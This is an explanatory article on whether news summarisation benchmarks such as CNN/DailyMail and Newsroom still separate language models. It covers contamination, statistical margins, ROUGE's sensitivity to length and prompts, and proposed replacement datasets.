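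A model can score lower on new articles even if it hadn't memorised the old ones. CNN/DailyMail's test set covers a single month, and another month's news has different people and events, and different proportions of sport and politics. Publishers also change how they write their summaries. Lau and colleagues warn that any comparison of old and new text mixes the effect of a model having seen the old text with the effects of changes like these.

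Lead-3 could serve as a control, because it can't memorise articles. Suppose a model's ROUGE-1 falls from 42 on the old articles to 37 on new ones, while Lead-3's falls from 40 to 36. Lead-3's four-point drop must come from differences in the articles and references. Unfamiliar names might explain the remaining point of the model's drop.

Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in quality between GPT-3's summaries of the older test articles and its summaries of the new ones, though they judged this by reading and did not measure it. Their impression is still some evidence against the idea that GPT-3 summarised well only because it had seen the articles in training. The small models also performed consistently on old and new articles.

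Newsroom's unreleased test portion has the same mix of publishers and years as the released one, so comparing scores on the two avoids the problem of changing news. A model that did much better on the released portion would probably have been trained on a copy of the dataset. But Grusky and colleagues withheld only their selection of pages. The pages themselves are public, and a model could have been trained on them through an ordinary web crawl. That would raise its scores on both portions, so the comparison would not reveal it.

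*FictionalQA* (2025) describes two stricter designs that researchers already use for other tasks: "living benchmarks", whose organisers keep replacing the test items, and private test sets, which developers can use only by submitting a system to a server. A living news benchmark would never run out of articles, but each edition would need new reference summaries. Its organisers would also have to rerun older systems on each edition, because scores from different editions would not be comparable.

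## Whether the datasets still separate today's models

A benchmark separates two models if their scores differ by more than chance would produce and the better model has the higher score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) argues that a benchmark's value depends on how well it distinguishes models, and that near-identical scores at the top make it a poor guide for choosing one. Scores often converge because models get almost every item right, as on HumanEval's programming problems. On CNN/DailyMail, however, no system comes close to 100 on ROUGE. Prompted models from 2022 to 2024 mostly scored between 35 and 40 on ROUGE-1, so the dataset separates them only if differences within that range reflect differences in summary quality.

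### How large a difference has to be

Part of any gap between two models depends on which articles happen to be in the test. Suppose a researcher subtracts model B's ROUGE-1 from model A's on every article, and these differences have a standard deviation of σ. With *n* articles, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is

$$\text{margin}=1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If σ is 10 points, the margins are:

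| Test articles | Margin in ROUGE points |
|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 |
| 11,490 (full CNN/DailyMail test set) | 0.2 |

The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, but a reasonable one. See and colleagues gave a margin of up to 0.25 for one model's score on the full test set, which implies that a model's scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points across articles. The difference between two models varies less because they tend to do well on the same articles. A standard deviation of 10 for that difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.73 between the two models' scores. If the correlation were only 0.5, the margins would be over a third wider.

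With the full test set, researchers can therefore detect score differences far too small for a reader to notice. But even a statistically certain difference can reflect only the length of the summaries. ROUGE-1 F1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose the reference has 50 words, and model A writes 50 words of which 20 match, scoring 40/100, or 0.40. Model B writes the same 50 words and adds 30 words of background, of which 3 match, scoring 46/130, or 0.35. If this happened throughout the test set, A would lead by 4.6 points, about 25 times the margin of error, even though B's summaries contained everything in A's.

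Iyer and Caragea asked three open models to summarise each of CNN/DailyMail's 11,490 test articles in a paragraph. Before they applied their own method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.9 ROUGE-1 points higher than Gemma 2 9B, a gap that chance can't explain. On BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities instead of counting matching words, all three models were within 0.01 of one another. The researchers had tuned each model's settings for BARTScore, which may have evened out those scores. On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, Gemma led Llama by 2.3 ROUGE-1 points. Llama's summaries clearly match the CNN/DailyMail references better, but these results don't establish that they are better summaries.

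### Small models on old and new articles

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* scored 21 models in the same way on both datasets. Nineteen were general-purpose language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The other two were the summarisation models BRIO and Pegasus. Each model summarised 500 test articles from each of CNN/DailyMail, Newsroom, XSum and BBC2024, a new collection of BBC articles published between January and March 2024.

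The researchers replaced the publishers' reference summaries with two-sentence summaries by two larger models, Qwen1.5 72B and Llama 2 70B. They calculated each summary's BERTScore against both and averaged the results. The table shows a selection, with "instruct" marking an instruction-tuned version:

| Model | XSum | Newsroom | CNN/DailyMail | BBC2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLlama, 0.46 billion parameters | 39.0 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
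| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 60.1 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| Pegasus, 0.57 billion | 61.4 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| BRIO, 0.41 billion | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.2 instruct, 1.2 billion | 72.8 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 74.9 | 72.4 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.2 instruct, 3.2 billion | 74.9 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

The four rankings agree closely. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models, 206 are in the same order on CNN/DailyMail as on Newsroom. CNN/DailyMail agrees with XSum and BBC2024 on 203 pairs each. The agreement with BBC2024 suggests that the ranking didn't depend on which models had seen the older test articles.

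Much of this agreement comes from the wide range in the models' quality. LiteLlama's summary of a football match between Manchester City and Manchester United keeps repeating that the referee "was not aware". Any sensible score would put LiteLlama near the bottom on any collection of news. At the top, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Llama 3.2 model differ by 0.05 points on CNN/DailyMail and by 0.8 on BBC2024.

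A small human evaluation had the same limitation. Six people rated the relevance of five models' summaries of 20 BBC2024 articles, and their average ratings ranked the models in the same order as BERTScore. The averages ran from 1.37 to 4.23 out of 5, so most of the order was easy to get right. The top two models averaged 4.23 and 4.20, with three people rating Llama higher and three rating Phi-3 Mini higher.

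According to earlier work cited in the study, 500 articles per dataset are enough to differentiate models. That holds for most pairs of models in the study, but not for the closest ones. Testing so many pairs also produces false positives. If all 21 models were equally good, about ten of the 210 pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

The study then compared its best small models with larger ones on BBC2024, this time using only Llama 2's references. The faithfulness column gives the share of summaries that an automatic detector classed as consistent with the article:

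| Model | BERTScore | Faithful | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 97.6% | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 instruct, 3.2 billion | 75.0 | 95.6% | 70 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 74.7 | 95.6% | 59 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 73.8 | 98.4% | 86 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 76.1 | 95.8% | 71 |

The largest Qwen2 model scored lower than a Llama model less than a twentieth of its size, despite having the highest faithfulness score. The researchers conclude that small models can replace large ones for news summaries on phones and similar devices. The references may instead favour models that write like Llama 2. In the main comparison, the larger Llama 3.2 model led Phi-3 Mini on BBC2024 by 0.4 points when scored against Qwen's references and by 1.2 when scored against Llama's. This pattern isn't general, since a small Qwen2 model also scored higher against Llama's references than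 against Qwen's.

Scoring against model-written references can also penalise better models. If a new model chooses facts better than Llama 2 did in 2023, its summaries will differ from Llama 2's and lose points. High scores in this study therefore show that a small model summarises much like Llama 2 70B, but not that it summarises as well as the best current models.

### Changing the prompt changes the ranking

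Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, compared six open models from 2023 and early 2024 on 2,000 test articles from each dataset. They scored the summaries against the publishers' references and tried several prompts. From Newsroom they used only articles with abstractive references. The figures are ROUGE-1:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, no length given | CNN/DailyMail, two sentences | CNN/DailyMail, best prompt | Newsroom, one sentence |
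|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.0 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.4 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.0 | 36.1 | 37.4 | 23.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.9 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.7 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

When prompted only for a concise and comprehensive summary, Mistral ranked first and Llama 2 70B second to last. When prompted for an extractive summary in two sentences, Llama 2 70B gained 8.8 points and ranked first. Ten of the 15 pairs of models reversed order between the two prompts.

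Length probably explains most of that gain. With the two-sentence prompt, Llama 2 70B's BERTScore precision rose from 86.0 to 87.9, while its BERTScore recall fell from 88.5 to 87.2. A shorter summary would have this effect because it contains less that doesn't match the reference but also leaves out more of what the reference covers.

With each model's best prompt, the six scores lie within 1.5 points. The margin for 2,000 articles is about 0.4, so the gap between the first and last models is real. But Mixtral and Gemma are the only neighbours in the ranking that differ by more than the margin, and Gemma comes first on Newsroom. The last two columns show that the datasets rank 8 of the 15 pairs of models differently, about as many as expected from two unrelated rankings.

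The datasets agreed closely in the small-model study, but that study included some very poor models, scored all outputs against references written to the same instruction, and used a single prompt for all four datasets. Aly and colleagues' six models are much closer in ability, and the two publishers' references differ in length and style. When models are close in ability, house style and prompt wording affect the ranking more.

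Newsroom's abstractive references may separate language models from simple copying. In the original Newsroom paper, Lead-3 scored only 13.7 on the abstractive part of the validation set. All six language models scored at least nine points higher, a gap too large for differences in ROUGE software to explain. On CNN/DailyMail, even the best of the six scored below Lead-3's usual 40. But Newsroom scores also depend on the prompt. Mistral's score dropped from 23.6 to 17.3 when the prompt asked for "a concise summary" instead of one sentence.

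### How far apart larger models are

Human ratings show clearer differences on some qualities than on others. Min and colleagues collected ratings for 25 CNN/DailyMail articles and 125 English documents of five other kinds. Across all 150, the six large language models from 2024 scored as follows:

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
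| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 54.8 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0 | 37.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 39.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0 | 50.9 | 84.9 |

The models are within six points of one another on faithfulness but nearly 18 points apart on completeness, the share of a document's key facts that the summary includes. Completeness separates Gemma and Llama from the other four models, which score close together. The news part alone is too small to distinguish models with similar scores. If the difference in completeness between two models varied by 20 points from article to article, the margin of error for 25 articles would be about 8 points.

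A newer experiment suggests that models also perform similarly on difficult news articles. Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways to pick the best of 20 models for each article. One simple method learned from just 20 randomly assigned summaries and their AI-judged scores, yet its choices scored on average only 0.014 to 0.017 below the best available summary on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such a poorly informed choice would probably have led to a larger loss if the 20 models had been far apart. When the researchers used a version of the score that stretches differences around 0.9, the same method's average loss over several settings rose from 0.015 to 0.038. Many summaries may therefore have scored near 0.9, where differences on the ordinary scale are small. Small differences in an AI judge's scores also don't reliably predict which of two good summaries people would prefer.

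### Where the datasets are still in use

CNN/DailyMail works better for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing different models. In 2026, researchers used it to test BLooP, the method that makes a model copy more word pairs, and to study how small models learn from larger ones' summaries. When the model, prompt and articles stay the same, a change in score must come from the new method. The score may still reflect a change in the summaries' length or amount of copying rather than their quality, so a paper should report length and copying too.

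Speed testing depends even less on the quality of the references. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, uses CNN/DailyMail in MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast computer systems run AI models. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), the task runs Llama 3.1 8B on data-centre systems and smaller "edge" systems. It replaced an older task that ran GPT-J on the same articles.

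MLCommons chose the dataset because it is popular and public, and because its long inputs and short outputs differ from those in other speed tests. The average article has 778 tokens and the average output 73. In the standard online test, the system must produce the first token within 2 seconds and each later one within 0.1 seconds, so a summary of average length may take just over 9 seconds. A stricter interactive test allows less than 3 seconds for the same summary.

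ROUGE is used here only to check that a faster version of a model still produces good enough summaries. Companies often speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which can make its output worse. An entry in the main division must therefore reach at least 99% of the model's ROUGE scores with ordinary 16-bit numbers. If the original scored 40, the faster version would need 39.6. The test uses 13,368 validation articles, or a random 5,000 for edge systems, so the margins of error would be about 0.2 and 0.3 points with the standard deviation assumed above. Two versions of the same model should differ less than that standard deviation implies, so a loss of 0.4 points would be detectable.

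This is a sensible use of an imperfect reference, because the test checks whether the output has changed, not whether the summary is good. Both versions write in the same style, so neither gets an advantage from it. A speed test also doesn't need to be difficult for the newest models. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports that Llama 2 70B, from 2023, was still the most popular test in the 2026 round.

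General test suites have less reason to keep an old summarisation task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced Stanford University's HELM suite, included CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) presented a shorter suite of nine tasks, from school mathematics to legal reasoning, with no news summarisation. They explained some of their other cuts, such as dropping a search task because it was expensive to run, but gave no reason for dropping news summarisation.

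The difficulty of scoring summaries was probably part of the reason. Liang and colleagues call the scoring of generated text "challenging in general" and defend their own word-matching scores because most answers in the new suite are short and predictable, whereas news summaries are neither. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the documentation for the suite's software, now gives tests of knowledge, scientific reasoning and instruction following as examples, and says that the project is in maintenance mode. CNN/DailyMail remains in some evaluation software, however. *Convert dataset to Parquet*, a record of changes at Hugging Face, shows a ready-made summarisation task that includes both CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

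### Keep, repair or replace

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that "we may have reached the limit of single document news summarization". In their study, summaries by hired writers and Instruct Davinci tied, and readers disagreed about which were better. They argue that as models approach human quality, evaluations need more articles and more precise ratings to find any difference. Treating a human summary as the correct answer also becomes too restrictive when a model's summary may be just as good.

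They did not conclude that researchers should abandon the old datasets. They thought the datasets could still help to evaluate new models "if evaluation is done correctly", and they showed that better references can make ROUGE more useful. The small-model study tested this idea further. It rescored summaries that people had already rated for relevance, replacing the publishers' references with summaries by Llama 2 70B. The figures are system-level taus with the human ratings:

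| Rated summaries | ROUGE-L, publisher's reference | ROUGE-L, Llama 2 reference | BERTScore, publisher's reference | BERTScore, Llama 2 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues, XSum | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| SummEval, CNN/DailyMail | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The new references improved all six correlations with relevance, most of all where the original references had done worst. They helped less with coherence, where ROUGE-L's average correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.37. This is a good argument for keeping the datasets, since the articles are sound and new references make scores on them more informative. But the rated systems date from 2017 to 2022, and Llama 2 could write better summaries than many of them. Its references may be less useful for ranking models that are better than Llama 2.

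Asking human raters narrower questions may be a more lasting fix. The tie came from a question about overall preference. People agree much more when they check whether a summary contains particular facts, and the 2024 models differed widely on that measure. The limit that Zhang and colleagues describe may therefore apply mainly to questions about preference. Narrower questions are only a partial fix, because someone has to decide which facts matter and people have to rate each new model's summaries.

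Researchers who want to replace the datasets have several options, each of which solves a different problem. CCSum, which Jiang and Dreyer introduced in 2024, addresses errors in the references. Its articles come from a large public crawl of news sites, and the reference for each article is the opening of a similar article from another publisher. Extensive filtering removes pairs that don't match, which is why Iyer and Caragea chose CCSum as a more accurate test than CNN/DailyMail. They had to ask its creators for access because copyright prevents open distribution of the articles.

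ROUGE still favours models that imitate the references on CCSum, even though those references are cleaner. A FLAN-T5 model fine-tuned on CCSum had a ROUGE-L of 56.0, compared with 41.5 for GPT-3.5 and 39.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which was fine-tuned on it. On CNN/DailyMail, the gap between a fine-tuned Pegasus and Llama 3.1 was only about five points. The same three open models also scored further apart on CCSum, with Llama almost 13 ROUGE-1 points above Gemma. This wider spread may not mean that CCSum separates models better, because all three received the same open request for a paragraph, and a model whose paragraphs happened to resemble a news opening would have had a large advantage. Like CNN/DailyMail, CCSum has only one reference per article, and because its references are news openings, they also reflect journalists' habits.

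BBC2024 addresses exposure, but only for models trained before its articles appeared, and it comes from a single publisher.

Min and colleagues' collection addresses both scoring and variety. Its 150 documents include news, government reports, medical papers, meetings, interviews and booking conversations, and each is also translated into Chinese, which allows a second comparison. The key facts depend on the type of document, and for news they include the main topic, background, official statements and likely consequences. Two experts preferred these lists of key facts to those of an earlier benchmark 75% of the time.

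Language models chose those facts, however. GPT-4o proposed and sorted them, then GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B voted on which to keep. All three were also among the summarisers tested. There is no obvious sign that this helped them, since Gemini had the highest completeness and Llama was second to last. But if all three models miss a fact, no summary can be marked down for omitting it. The human annotation is also hard to repeat for every new release, since it took almost 200,000 judgments to cover eight models in two languages.

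Zhang and colleagues favour a larger change, testing summaries in applications where users' needs are clearer. Stanford's HELM software now includes a task of this kind, in which a model summarises a call to a company's IT helpdesk in under 200 words. A technician who takes over the case needs to know the fault, what the caller has tried and what remains to be done, so raters have less room to disagree about what belongs in the summary. A publisher would still need a news benchmark, because call transcripts don't put the most important information first, as news articles usually do, and newspaper readers have no single task to complete.
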